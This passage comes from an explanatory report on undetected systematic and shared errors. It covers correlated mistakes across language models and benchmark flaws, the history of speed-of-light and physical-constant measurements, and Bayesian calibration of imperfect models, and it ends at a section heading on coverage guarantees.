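Some shared errors come from habits that have little to do with knowledge. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) gave 24 models the same 500 questions four times, moving the options to different letters each time. Apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern in the models' shared successes and errors followed the letter of the correct answer. This pattern depended heavily on one small model that answered "A" 81 percent of the time.

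Mistakes in the tests can also look like shared errors. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that 37 models all missed the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000, and that in some cases they agreed because the test was flawed. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) first reported that 67 models had all failed 17 of 330 mathematics problems. An audit then traced all 17 to errors in the evaluation, mostly reference answers written in a form that no response could match, and *When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win* (2026) gives the corrected count as zero. After the audit, several other sets of mathematics, science and programming problems also contained no question that every model failed. The one remaining shared failure, among 124 questions from another test, was on a question that reviewers judged ambiguous.

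So failures shared by every model appear to be much rarer than the results for pairs might suggest. Both findings can be true because a single correct model out of 67 prevents a universal failure, even though most of the others may still agree on a wrong answer. Correlations between pairs do not determine how often all the models fail. Suppose three models are each wrong on half the questions, with no correlation between any two. If the third is wrong only when exactly one of the other two is wrong, and always in that case, all three never fail together. If instead it is wrong whenever the other two are both right or both wrong, and only then, all three fail on a quarter of the questions.

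A person who has only the models' answers also needs to know which one to trust, and a vote may not help. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models labelled about 1,000 items, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the formula given earlier, they were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, although independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. (After the mathematics audit, it would be worth checking the labels on those 51 items.)

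Choosing models from different developers helps less than people might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked how often two models both accept a false claim. If each accepts a share p of false claims and their errors have a correlation of r, the answer is

p² + r × p(1 − p)

If each model errs 25 percent of the time (p = 0.25), lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint errors only from 13 to 11 percent, because much of the overlap would occur even if the errors were independent. Using a probe that read each model's internal activity, Gorbett and colleagues found the same drop in correlation when they paired models from different families instead of the same one. Joint errors fell from 9.8 to 8.9 percent with that probe but rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 percent, with a second kind of probe.

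Selecting models more deliberately may work better. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) measured how well a program could compress two models' responses together, which indicates how much structure the responses share. Groups of five models chosen to differ on this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups.

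Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key. They gave two models pairs of opposite claims, such as that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and that it is larger. Exactly one claim in each pair must be true, a fact that comes from logic and not from the models' answers. If both models label both claims true, they therefore share an error. But if both label only the false claim true, their answers are consistent and the check does not detect the error.

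## How large have undetected systematic errors been?

Undetected systematic errors have often been several times as large as the uncertainty scientists stated at the time. The clearest evidence comes from physics, because physicists keep remeasuring some quantities with better instruments. A much more precise later value shows how far off the earlier results were.

### The speed of light

According to Beauchemin and Staley (2026), in *Uncertainty*, metrologists fixed the speed of light at exactly 299,792.458 km/s in 1983 and use it to define the metre. They relied on a 1972 measurement with an uncertainty of 1.1 metres per second and on its agreement with results from other laboratories.

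Early errors were large even when experimenters looked hard for them. In 1876 the French physicist Alfred Cornu reported the speed of light as 300,400 ± 300 km/s in a 300-page paper with at least 75 pages on possible errors. The ±300 was the precision Cornu had aimed for, and he argued that each source of error was small enough to allow it. His result was 608 km/s too high, about twice the stated margin.

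*Escape from Zanzibar* (Isaac, 2022) describes a smaller error that many more people shared. In 1929 Albert Michelson began a new measurement of the speed of light near Laguna Beach, California. A rotating mirror sent light to a fixed mirror, which reflected it back. The rotating mirror turned slightly while the light travelled, which shifted the image, and the size of the shift gave the travel time. Michelson died early in the project, but Pease and Pearson continued it and took almost 3,000 readings over two years. The result, published in 1935, was 299,774 ± 6 km/s.

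Other experimenters soon got similar values by a different method. Anderson (1937) and Hüttel (1940) made the brightness of a beam vary in regular waves, sent the light along two paths of different lengths, and measured how far out of step the two beams arrived. Both found 299,771 km/s, with uncertainties of 15 and 10 km/s respectively. Anderson's refined 1941 measurement gave 299,776 ± 14 km/s.

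Raymond Birge, a Berkeley physicist who compiled recommended values of physical constants, then took a weighted average of eight results and got 299,776 ± 4. Bokulich and Bocchi recount in *Kuhn's '5th Law of Thermodynamics'* that Birge hoped in 1941 that the value had at last "settled down".

The first signs that the official speed of light was too low came from wartime radar. A radar set finds a distance by multiplying a signal's travel time by its speed, so a speed that is 16.5 km/s too low makes distances about 5.5 metres too short per 100 km. Engineers working on Oboe, a British system that guided bombers when visibility was poor, noticed consistent discrepancies when they used the official speed. Most of these disappeared when they used 299,787.6 km/s instead.

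Carl Aslakson found a similar problem when he used Shoran, an American radar system, for land surveys. Its distances did not match those that surveyors had measured on the ground. Aslakson checked the equipment and calculations for errors, then as a last resort calculated the speed of light that each ground distance implied. The average was 299,792.4 km/s. Mary Jane Camplair of the Army Map Service had independently analysed the same kind of discrepancy, and her correction implied 299,792.3 km/s. She also confirmed that the discrepancy varied with distance. This suggested that the assumed speed was wrong, because a fixed delay in the equipment would have added the same amount to every distance.

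Laboratory results also shifted. Essen measured the speed of radio waves in a metal cavity, and Bergstrand timed light over several kilometres. The table compares the main values with the modern value.

| Result | Value (km/s) | Actual error (km/s) | Actual error ÷ stated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birge's recommendation, 1929 | 299,796 ± 4 | +3.5 | 0.9 |
| Michelson, Pease and Pearson, 1935 | 299,774 ± 6 | −18.5 | 3.1 |
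| Anderson, 1937 | 299,771 ± 15 | −21.5 | 1.4 |
| Hüttel, 1940 | 299,771 ± 10 | −21.5 | 2.1 |
| Anderson, 1941 | 299,776 ± 14 | −16.5 | 1.2 |
| Birge's recommendation, 1941 | 299,776 ± 4 | −16.5 | 4.1 |
| Essen, 1947 | 299,793 ± 9 | +0.5 | 0.1 |
| Bergstrand, 1949 | 299,796 ± 2 | +3.5 | 1.8 |
| Aslakson, 1949 | 299,792.4 ± 2.4 | −0.1 | under 0.1 |
| Bergstrand, 1950 | 299,792.7 ± 0.25 | +0.2 | 1.0 |

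Birge's 1941 recommended value for the speed of light was off by 16.5 km/s, about four times its stated uncertainty. His 1929 recommendation was much closer to the true value. Anderson's stated errors were reasonable individually, but combining the results as if their errors were independent reduced the stated uncertainty to 4 km/s without reducing the error they shared.

The likelihood of a gap of four error bars depends on what the ±4 meant. Isaac treats it as a standard deviation, and a normal distribution would then give a gap this large about once in 25,000 cases. But Birge worked with probable errors, which give a range that should contain the true value half the time. If the ±4 was a probable error, the gap was about 2.8 standard deviations, which would occur roughly once in 180 cases.

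Physicists adopted the new value gradually. A survey published in January 1951 recommended a compromise between the older and newer results. The next major review, using data available in 1952, excluded all results earlier than Aslakson's.

### Why the wrong values agreed

In 1957, Birge reviewed the eight results behind the 1941 recommendation. Six investigators had obtained them by four different methods, and the results agreed about twice as well as their stated errors implied they should. The four values from 1935 to 1941 in the table also agree more closely than expected, with a standard deviation of about 2.4 km/s where their error bars suggest roughly 12.

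Birge found it hard to believe that different methods would all have systematic errors of similar size in the same direction. His 1957 article gave an explanation that, according to Bokulich and Bocchi, came from a conversation with the Nobel Prize-winning experimental physicist Ernest Lawrence. A new precision experiment usually has many faults at first and gives results far from the accepted value. The investigator looks for the faults and fixes them one by one until the result is close to that value, and then stops.

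Suppose an apparatus has three faults, which lower its result by 20, 15 and 17 km/s. The first result is 299,740 km/s. Fixing one fault raises it to 299,760, and fixing another raises it to 299,775. If the accepted value is 299,776, the experiment seems to work, and nobody looks for the third fault. Another laboratory with different faults could stop at almost the same number, because it compares its results with the same accepted value. The two experiments would then share an error even though they share no equipment, data or theory.

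Results from the same period tend to cluster, which physicists call the bandwagon effect. It may have long affected measurements of the speed of light. Birge calculated that five results from before 1907 agreed well with each other but averaged 299,873 km/s, about 80 km/s too high. Some physicists took such shifts in the measured value as evidence that the speed of light itself was changing.

Lawrence's explanation fits the later results better than the first result. When Michelson, Pease and Pearson's result appeared, Birge's published recommendation had recently been 299,796, so a wish to match it would have pulled their result up, not down. Their error must have had some other cause. But by 1934 Birge was recommending 299,776 ± 4, partly from their preliminary data, which gave Anderson and Hüttel a number to aim for. Bergstrand later got a much higher value with the same kind of light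 modulator, so the method did not have to give a low one. This evidence is circumstantial, since nobody knows exactly when each experimenter stopped looking for faults. To keep the result from influencing when they stop, some physicists now use blind analysis, which hides it until they have finished correcting for errors.

The 1935 data also gave reason to suspect a larger error. Most of the readings clustered around 299,774 km/s, but many others were widely scattered. Birge divided them into a sharp peak of "good" observations and a flat spread of "bad" ones, which presumably had unknown systematic errors. The ±6 was the standard deviation of the good observations alone. The standard deviation of all the readings was 13.3 km/s, and the modern value is only about 1.4 of these larger standard deviations from the 1935 result.

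The bad readings could not have told anyone that the average was too low. They did show that something unexplained was affecting the apparatus, and leaving them out of the error estimate removed that sign. (Even the ±6 was cautious by one standard. The usual formula for the standard error of an average, 13.3/√3,000, gives 0.24 km/s, and the result was about 76 times that far from the truth.)

Isaac argues that precision eventually breaks a bandwagon. Shoran's readings were so consistent that nobody could dismiss their mismatch with the ground surveys as noise. The argument seems right, but precision had also made the 1935 result persuasive. Unlike Birge, Aslakson had a set of distances that surveyors had measured without using the speed of light.

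### Other physical constants

Estimates of the astronomical unit, the average distance from the Earth to the Sun, show a similar problem to those of the speed of light. *Statistics and the Question of Standards* (Stigler, 1996) reproduces a table of 15 values that researchers reported between 1895 and 1961, each with a range of possible values. Every value after the first fell outside the range given with the previous one. Only two of the 15 ranges contain today's figure of about 92.956 million miles.

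The statistician William Youden, who compiled that table, wrote in *Systematic Errors in Physical Constants* (1961) that when two laboratories measured the same constant, the difference between their results was "almost always a large multiple" of the error that either had estimated. He thought the calculated errors had little or nothing to do with the real ones.

Youden's explanation was that many small systematic errors add up. Suppose ten parts of an experiment, such as a thermometer, a resistor and a ruler, each shift the result by one unit, up or down with equal probability. The shifts partly cancel, but the result is still off by at least four units in about a third of laboratories and by at least six in about a ninth. The typical error is √10 ≈ 3.2 units, and the typical difference between two laboratories is √20 ≈ 4.5 units.

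In one of Youden's examples, experimenters measured the acceleration due to gravity with 32 drops using one measuring rule and 32 using another. The averages were 980.6139 and 980.6124 cm/s², a difference of about eight standard errors. With only one rule, they could not have detected this error. Youden conceded that both rules could still share a further error that the comparison would miss.

Youden also calculated that, with only two results whose errors are independent and normally distributed, a 95 percent interval for the true value has to be 13 times as wide as the gap between them. For 299,774 and 299,776 km/s, the interval runs from 299,762 to 299,788 km/s, still entirely below the true speed of light. The calculation allows for large errors but assumes that they are independent.

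*Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff 2002, a reprint of a 1986 paper) describes two more cases. Robert Millikan's 1912 measurement of the electron's charge was off by 0.6 percent, or three standard deviations, because it used a faulty value for the viscosity of air. Physicists took 15 years to discover this. In the other case, six measurements of a slight asymmetry in the behaviour of certain particles, all made before 1973, agreed reasonably well, but later and more accurate ones differed from their average by about seven standard deviations. Nobody had traced the difference to a fault in the experiments.

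Henrion and Fischhoff also measured how often such surprises happened, using a "surprise index". *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (Hammitt and Shlyakhter, 1999) describes this index as the share of new results that fall more than 2.3 old standard deviations from the old result. If the old values and error bars were right and new results followed the same normal distribution, the index would be 2 percent. For physical constants it ranged from about 10 to 40 percent. People do about as badly when they answer factual questions with ranges they are 98 percent sure of, typically missing 20 to 45 percent of the time.

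Model forecasts may do worse. Shlyakhter and colleagues examined nearly 400 projections of 1990 energy demand that the US Department of Energy published in 1983, 1985 and 1987 with low, middle and high values. The later projections were generally closer to actual demand, but their ranges were also narrower. Relative to their ranges, the 1987 projections were as far off as the 1983 ones.

Shlyakhter described such errors with a distribution in which the true standard deviation is larger than the stated one by an uncertain factor. When this distribution is fitted to the energy projections, almost half of outcomes fall more than two stated standard deviations from the forecast. The share is about a quarter when it is fitted to physical measurements, and 5 percent under a normal distribution. The department did not state a probability for its low-to-high ranges, so the energy figure assumes that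 each range is a 68 percent interval.

### Disagreements across fields

The largest study of this kind is *Not Normal*, in which the physicist David Bailey collected about 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. Each quantity had at least five measurements with stated uncertainties. For every pair of measurements of the same quantity, Bailey divided the difference by the combined uncertainty. For example, if one team reports 80 ± 3 and another reports 100 ± 4, the combined uncertainty is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the results differ by 20/5 = 4 standard uncertainties.

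The table shows how often pairs disagreed by more than a given number of standard uncertainties. "Between laboratories" refers to exercises in which many laboratories measure the same thing, such as the age of an archaeological sample, without knowing the expected answer.

| Field | Measurements | More than 2 | More than 3 | More than 5 | More than 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between laboratories | 14,097 | 35% | 23% | 12% | 4.2% |
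| Nuclear physics | 12,380 | 16% | 8.2% | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| Particle physics | 8,469 | 16% | 7.5% | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| Medicine | 5,580 | 18% | 7.4% | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| Physical constants | 320 | 22% | 14% | 7.8% | 2.9% |
| Normal distribution | – | 4.6% | 0.27% | 0.00006% | practically none |

Disagreements of more than two standard uncertainties were three to eight times as common as a normal distribution predicts, and the excess was far greater for larger disagreements. Under a normal distribution, disagreements of more than ten standard uncertainties are tens of quadrillions of times rarer than those of more than five. Among the physical constants, they were less than three times rarer. Widening every error bar by the same factor would not account for this pattern, because the predicted distribution would still be normal, only broader.

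Some of the largest errors had simple causes. At the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a ring that held samples in position slipped slowly over 35 years and distorted measurements of several radioactive half-lives. A German team's 1996 measurement of the strength of gravity was 50 standard uncertainties from the accepted value, and the team took eight years to trace the error to a plausible but false assumption about one component.

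Old or careless work does not explain the pattern. Most of the measurements in the comparisons between laboratories were less than 16 years old, and removing results from before 2000 made little difference in most fields. The constants did no better despite their importance, although a good part of their excess came from Newton's gravitational constant, which is notoriously difficult to measure. Bailey suggests that as better instruments reduce random error, systematic errors that used to be too small to notice become large compared with the new error bars.

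The table also offers some evidence of bandwagons. The laboratories that did not know what answer to expect disagreed the most. They also differ from the physicists in other ways, including their subjects and skills. But even the national laboratories that compare important measurement standards disagreed by more than five standard uncertainties in 6.2 percent of pairs, more than twice the rate in particle physics. In physics, results published close together also agreed better than results published many years apart. Shared expectations or shared methods could cause this. Medical results did not show the effect.

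Disagreements between six leading national laboratories came much closer to a normal distribution when they measured physical standards such as length and mass. These laboratories take great care to share methods and compare results regularly. Their results had the usual excess of large disagreements when they measured chemical standards, such as the amount of mercury in salmon. Shared methods can also make results agree without making them right, so the better record on physical standards is not purely a sign of smaller errors.

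Thompson and Ellison introduced the term "dark uncertainty" for scatter between laboratories' results that their stated uncertainties don't account for. In six of 28 comparisons of chemical measurements, the results scattered more than five times as widely as expected. In psychology, the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 published studies in 2015. Bailey could compare 87 of the repeats with the originals and found that 31 percent differed by more than two standard uncertainties and 2.3 percent by more than five. Journals' preference for striking results probably explains part of these differences.

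### What the record leaves out

These studies count disagreements, which can have causes other than systematic error. In one comparison of radioactivity in water, a laboratory reported 139,352 units when the true value was about 31, which was surely a simple mistake. The largest disagreement in the medical data concerned fever after two types of whooping cough vaccine, and much of it probably arose because the studies covered different populations and defined side effects differently. Large disagreements can also occur when researchers underestimate random errors.

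The opposite problem, that comparing results cannot reveal an error they share, is probably more serious. Ensembles of models have the same limitation. By Bailey's measure, the disagreement between Anderson's 1937 result and Hüttel's is zero, although both were 21.5 km/s too low. The disagreement between the 1935 result and Anderson's 1941 result is only 0.13 on the same measure. Before Essen's and Aslakson's results, anyone studying disagreements would have counted these four results as a success.

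The same could be true of values that scientists accept today. Grégis (2018), in *Assessing accuracy in measurement*, shows that recommended values of the Planck constant, a basic quantity in quantum physics, converged between 1941 and 2014 but several times jumped well outside the previous error bars. Metrologists have since fixed that constant by definition, as they did the speed of light, but they still have to measure others, such as Newton's gravitational constant. The current values of those constants could also be wrong by more than their stated uncertainty. Nobody can check this directly, because the only way to learn their true values is to measure them. The historical record therefore contains only the errors that someone eventually found, and nobody knows how many remain.

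The record also comes mostly from fields that are good at finding errors. The uncertainty of a typical measurement in nuclear or particle physics halves about every 15 years, and for the physical constants it falls twice as fast, so a hidden error has a fair chance of being found within a career. Medicine has no such trend. In Bailey's data, a new medical result typically had an uncertainty about 1.6 times that of the best earlier one, because greater precision requires many more patients. Nobody has data to check the output of the irrigation models that Puy and colleagues studied, so there is no comparable record of how wrong those models have been.

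## What can data and experiments on the model reveal?

Comparing a model with data can reveal a systematic error if the error causes a pattern in the differences between them. Rerunning the model with changed assumptions can show how much its results depend on those assumptions. But fitting the model to data can hide an error by adjusting the parameters to compensate for it, and finding the cause of an error usually requires knowledge from outside the data.

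### Patterns in the residuals

The simplest check uses the residuals, the gaps between the data and a fitted model's predictions. Suppose someone fits a straight line to five points on the curve y = x², at x = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The best least-squares line is y = 4x − 2, and the residuals are 2, −1, −2, −1 and 2. Their average can't reveal the poor fit, because it is zero for any least-squares line that includes a constant. The problem is visible in their order, since the line is too low at both ends and too high in the middle. In a long series, random noise would rarely produce this kind of pattern. No measure of the residuals' spread can detect it, because shuffling them would destroy the pattern but leave the spread unchanged.

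*Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends allowing for an error in the model itself when the residuals vary smoothly with the conditions of the experiment. The pattern may be too faint to see, though. O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, gives the example of a machine that turns effort into work. The model is

work = β × effort

where β is the machine's efficiency, and its true value is 0.65. Friction makes the real machine fall further below this line as the effort increases:

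real work = 0.65 × effort / (1 + 0.05 × effort)

The best-fitting line for efforts from 0.1 to 4 has a slope of 0.565 and stays within 0.1 of the real curve. Judging by the margins O'Hagan reports, the noise in each reading has a standard deviation of about 0.25. At an effort of 1.5 the line is 0.06 too low, and it takes about 70 readings at that effort for a gap that small to reach two standard errors.

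### Why a good fit does not exclude an error

Another common check is to fit a model to part of the data and test it on the rest. This catches a model that has fitted the noise in its training data, because the noise in the held-out data is different. It does not catch an error that affects both parts equally, such as the one caused by the leaking gutter above the rain gauge.

A modeller who chooses between two efficiency values by their held-out errors can choose the wrong one. With a slope of 0.565, the line typically misses the machine's real output by about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 when the slope is the true efficiency, 0.65. The lower slope does better because the model leaves out friction, and a low efficiency partly makes up for that.

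In *Process-based models*, a practical exercise for ecologists, Cameron (2024) used a model of ecosystem carbon to generate artificial data, then deleted the roots from the model and refitted it. The refitted model matched the vegetation and soil data almost as if nothing were missing, because changes in its other parameters compensated for the missing roots.

The error became visible when Cameron kept all 2,048 soil readings but only six of the vegetation readings. The model then fit the plentiful soil data but not the vegetation data. But the poor fit alone was not enough to identify the cause, because the results looked very similar when Cameron restored the roots and instead reduced every soil reading by 20 percent, as a faulty instrument might.

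Tests reveal more when the held-out data come from different conditions from the data used to fit the model. At an effort of 6, the line with a slope of 0.565 predicts 3.39, but the machine produces 3.00, and a few readings would show the gap. Modellers can also fit the same model to different ranges and see whether the parameters change. The table shows O'Hagan's estimates of the machine's efficiency, with their standard deviations.

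| Readings | Efforts 0.1 to 2 | Efforts 0.1 to 4 | Efforts 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 ± 0.063 | 0.562 ± 0.029 | 0.533 ± 0.023 |
| 31 | 0.656 ± 0.038 | 0.570 ± 0.017 | 0.529 ± 0.011 |
| 91 | 0.611 ± 0.021 | 0.571 ± 0.012 | 0.528 ± 0.007 |
| Unlimited | 0.605 | 0.565 | 0.529 |

With 11 readings, the estimates from low and high efforts agree, but with 91 they differ by nearly four standard deviations, a clear sign that the model is wrong. In the middle column, the estimate is 3 standard deviations from the true value with 11 readings and more than 6 with 91, so anyone with only those data would become more confident in the wrong answer.

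If an estimate changes as data are added, the change does not show whether the estimate is getting closer to the true value. In another of O'Hagan's examples, an object heats up in a hot medium and then cools as the medium cools. As the data covered longer periods, the estimate of the initial heating rate rose from 10.6 to 12.8, away from the true value of 10, but the estimate of the cooling parameter rose from 0.16 to 0.40, close to its true value of 0.41.

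### Adding a term for the model's own error

Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed a way to include a model's own error in the fit. They write each observation as

observation = model output + discrepancy + noise

The discrepancy is the difference between the real system and the model's output at its best parameter values. It can vary with the conditions and is represented by a Gaussian process, which here amounts to assuming that it is a smooth curve around zero. Fitting the parameters and the discrepancy together gives both an estimate of the parameters and a correction to the model's predictions.

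The difficulty is that a discrepancy can make up for any parameter value. The table shows the discrepancy required if the machine's efficiency were 0.65 or 0.55.

| Effort | Real work | Discrepancy if β = 0.65 | Discrepancy if β = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.619 | −0.031 | +0.069 |
| 2 | 1.182 | −0.118 | +0.082 |
| 3 | 1.696 | −0.254 | +0.046 |
| 4 | 2.167 | −0.433 | −0.033 |

For both efficiencies, the model's output plus the discrepancy exactly equals the real output, so even perfect data could not distinguish between them. Choosing one requires an assumption about the discrepancy. Assuming that it is probably close to zero favours 0.55, because the discrepancies in the last column are typically about a quarter of the size of those for the true efficiency.

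Using this machine, Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) showed in *Learning about Physical Parameters* that leaving out the discrepancy made the estimates of efficiency biased and overconfident. When they added a discrepancy that varied smoothly around zero, the posterior distribution for the efficiency became much wider and no longer narrowed around a wrong value as the data increased, but it still missed the true value. Predictions within the range of the data became accurate and improved with more readings, but more readings did not help predictions at an effort of 6, which was beyond that range.

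The analysis recovered the true efficiency, β, only after realistic knowledge about friction was added. The added assumptions were that the discrepancy was zero at zero effort, started out flat, and was falling at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5. If the discrepancy starts out flat, the slope of the real curve at zero effort must equal β, and readings at low effort can estimate that slope. Someone who understood machines could have supplied these facts, which could not be learned from the readings. Predicting far outside the data requires similar knowledge about conditions that nobody has observed, which O'Hagan calls "seriously challenging".

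Li and Xiong (2022), in *Physical Parameter Calibration*, give an example in which the estimate depends directly on such an assumption. The real system is 3x + sin(2πx) for x between 0 and 1, and the model is θx, so the correct value of θ is 3. The value that fits best is about 2.52, because the sine wave raises the output at low x and lowers it at high x. Their method requires the modeller to fix the average discrepancy in advance. Zero is the right choice here because the sine wave averages zero. With that choice, 31 readings and little noise, their estimates averaged 2.997.

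A wrong choice would pass straight into the answer. The real output averages 1.5 and the model's output averages θ/2, so an assumed average discrepancy of c gives

θ = 3 − 2c

A modeller who assumed 0.1 would get 2.8 however much data they collected. Sometimes physics provides at least the direction of the discrepancy. *Bayesian calibration of inexact computer models* (Plumlee, 2017) gives the example of a ball falling through air and a model that leaves out drag. No combination of gravity and starting speed makes the model match the ball's path exactly. Drag keeps the real ball higher than the model predicts, so Li and Xiong use a positive average discrepancy for this kind of experiment.

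The problem remains after two decades of work. According to *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026), the initial assumption about the discrepancy can affect the parameter estimates however much data people collect. *Posterior Geometry and Identifiability in Multi-Response Bayesian Calibration* (2026) notes that fitting several outputs at once can help, because a single set of parameter values must suit all of them. This does not fully solve the problem, since Cameron's ecosystem model fitted several outputs well even without its roots.

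### Experiments on the model itself

Modellers can learn about some errors without new data, by changing the model and running it again. In *Systematic structural discrepancy assessment for computer models*, Goldstein, Vernon and Cumming (2025) therefore divide discrepancy into two parts. Internal discrepancy comes from simplifications whose effects modellers can test by running the model with different choices. External discrepancy comes from everything else, including processes that nobody knew to model.

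The National Research Council's *Sources of Uncertainty and Error* (2012) describes a simulation of an aluminium rod hitting an aluminium plate at high speed. Engineers can estimate the error from a coarse grid by running the program on a finer one. They also assume that the metal behaves like a fluid with no strength, and a finer grid would not test that assumption. Measurements of real impacts could test it, but only under the conditions of the available experiments.

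Goldstein and colleagues assess internal discrepancy by running the model with its usual settings, then running it many times with random changes to quantities it normally holds fixed, such as starting conditions or rates that may in reality vary over time. The difference between the usual output and the average of the changed runs estimates the bias from holding those quantities fixed. The scatter of the changed runs gives a variance.

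Running the model with varied inputs can reveal the kind of bias that averaging causes. In the earlier example with the response x², running the model with inputs of 7 and 13 instead of a constant 10 would show that its usual output is 9 too low. The modeller can find this bias without observing the response, but needs to know how much the input really varies.

The researchers demonstrated the full procedure on a model of predators and prey, in which three rates control how fast the prey breed, how often predators catch them and how fast the predators die. For the "real" system they used a more complicated, partly random version. Its rates drifted up and down by as much as 5 percent, and it started with 1,910 prey and 710 predators, while the model assumed 2,000 and 800. They aimed to forecast the second peak in each population from data on the first.

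They began with 750 combinations of the three rates. They allowed a cautious 15 percent for discrepancy and rejected every combination whose output was more than three standard deviations from any observation of the first peak, which left 60. They reran the model for these 60 with random changes to the starting populations and with rates that varied slowly over time. Uncertainty about the starting populations mattered most early on, while the varying rates were sometimes more important later. The total discrepancy was well below 15 percent, even after they added a nominal 2 percent for external discrepancy.

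The reruns also showed how errors at different times were related, so the error in the first peak could be used to adjust the forecast of the second. Suppose the errors in the two peaks each have a standard deviation of 100 animals, and their correlation is 0.8. If the real first peak is 100 animals lower than the model predicted, the best forecast of the second peak falls by 80, and its standard deviation falls from 100 to 60. Goldstein and colleagues made this kind of adjustment for all 60 combinations. The forecasts moved closer to the actual second peak and became much less uncertain.

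The test was favourable because the researchers built the "real" system themselves, and their experiments varied starting populations and rates, two of the features in which that system differed from the model. The rates followed a different pattern of change in the experiments, so the experiments did not exactly reproduce the "real" system. But if a disease had also been killing the prey, rerunning the model would not have revealed it. Only the 2 percent for external discrepancy, a figure based on judgement, would have allowed for it.

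For external discrepancy, Goldstein and colleagues suggest imagining a better model and stating how its outputs would probably differ from the current model's. They argue that assessing each source of uncertainty separately avoids confusing parameters with discrepancy. These assessments rely on the modeller's judgement about how far each assumption could be wrong, so they still require the outside knowledge that Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan needed.

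### A simplification shared by five models

Yantovski-Barth, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When precision exceeds fidelity*, measured how one simplification affected mass estimates for the black hole at the centre of the galaxy NGC 4697. The speed of the gas orbiting the black hole reveals the total mass inside the gas's orbit, which includes stars as well as the black hole. The researchers used two sets of observations from the ALMA radio telescope, one about eight times sharper than the other, and analysed them separately and together.

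They compared five models of how the stars' mass is distributed. Two took the distribution mainly from images of the galaxy. The other three, named Sérsic, Nuker and Core-Sérsic after their formulas, inferred it from the motion of the gas while also estimating the black hole's mass.

Astronomers often express differences in mass in dex, a unit based on powers of ten. A difference of 1 dex is a factor of 10, and 0.1 dex is a factor of about 1.26. The average width of the models' posterior distributions was between 0.004 and 0.052 dex, or about 1 to 13 percent, depending on the data and the group of models. The spread between models was 0.08 to 0.10 dex, or about 20 to 26 percent, so the choice of model mattered 2 to 20 times as much as the uncertainty that each model reported. (Bayesian model averaging would have concealed most of this for the combined data, by giving one model 99.6 percent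 of the weight.)

All five models assumed that the gas gets dimmer exponentially with distance from the centre, so that spread could not show the effect of this assumption. To find out how it affected the estimated mass, the researchers calculated an influence map for each model, which shows how much the estimate changes when each data point changes slightly. In a simple average of 100 readings, for example, raising one reading by 1 unit raises the average by 0.01, so each reading has an influence of 0.01.

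For a complicated model, the influences come from the posterior distribution. The researchers drew 512 samples of parameter values from it and calculated the data each sample predicted. If samples with a heavier black hole tend to predict a higher value at some data point, raising that data point will raise the estimated mass. The covariance between the mass and the predicted value gives the size of the effect. This took 512 extra runs for each model and dataset, compared with about a million for the original fits.

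Next, the researchers estimated the error in the predicted data. They refitted only the brightness of the gas in each model, letting it take any non-negative value in each pixel, and kept everything else at its best-fitting value. They took the resulting change in the predicted data as their estimate of the error. To estimate the bias, they multiplied the change at each data point by that point's influence and added up the results. If three data points had influences of 0.02, −0.01 and 0.03 dex per unit and errors of 2, 1 and 1 units, the bias would be 0.04 − 0.01 + 0.03 = 0.06 dex.

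A flexible refit also fits some of the noise, so the researchers repeated it on 200 artificial datasets in which the exponential assumption was true and subtracted the average shift they found. The table shows the remaining biases in dex, with the standard deviations of the shifts in the artificial datasets after the ±.

| Model of the stars | Lower-resolution data | Higher-resolution data |
|---|---|---|
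| Images, without the bright nucleus | +0.001 ± 0.005 | +0.001 ± 0.004 |
| Images, with the bright nucleus | 0.000 ± 0.007 | −0.001 ± 0.005 |
| Sérsic | +0.221 ± 0.047 | +0.009 ± 0.012 |
| Nuker | +0.094 ± 0.035 | +0.004 ± 0.018 |
| Core-Sérsic | +0.086 ± 0.035 | +0.013 ± 0.019 |

With the lower-resolution data, the three models that inferred the stars' distribution from the gas overestimated the black hole's mass by 0.086 to 0.221 dex, or about 22 to 66 percent. The researchers attribute this to compensation, as with the machine and the ecosystem. These models could partly offset the wrong brightness by changing the stars' distribution. The data could not separate the stars' mass from the black hole's in the blurred central region, so a small change in one estimate altered the other. Images limited this adjustment in the other two models, and sharper observations made it easier to tell the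 two masses apart.

Correcting the bias brought the mass estimates from the two sets of observations closer together. Before the correction, the three models' average estimate was about 124 million times the Sun's mass from the lower-resolution data and 94 million from the sharper data. After it, the averages were 91 and 92 million. Both sets of observations are of the same black hole, so this agreement is good evidence for the correction.

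The method assumes that the estimated mass changes in proportion to the data, which may fail for large shifts. A consistency check, for which the ideal value is 1, gave 0.93 to 1.44 for most fits but 3.3 for the lower-resolution Sérsic fit, so the largest correction may be unreliable. The researchers also did not include the uncertainty of the corrections in their final ranges. In the sharper and combined data, a spread of about 0.08 dex between models remained after the correction.

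The researchers had to suspect the brightness assumption before they could test it. The residuals of all five models did show the same pattern, which disappeared after the refit. A pattern common to every model suggests that something they share is wrong, but the models also shared other assumptions, such as that the gas moves in circles in a thin disc. The researchers have not yet calculated how an error in that assumption would affect the mass.

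### What a coverage guarantee promises

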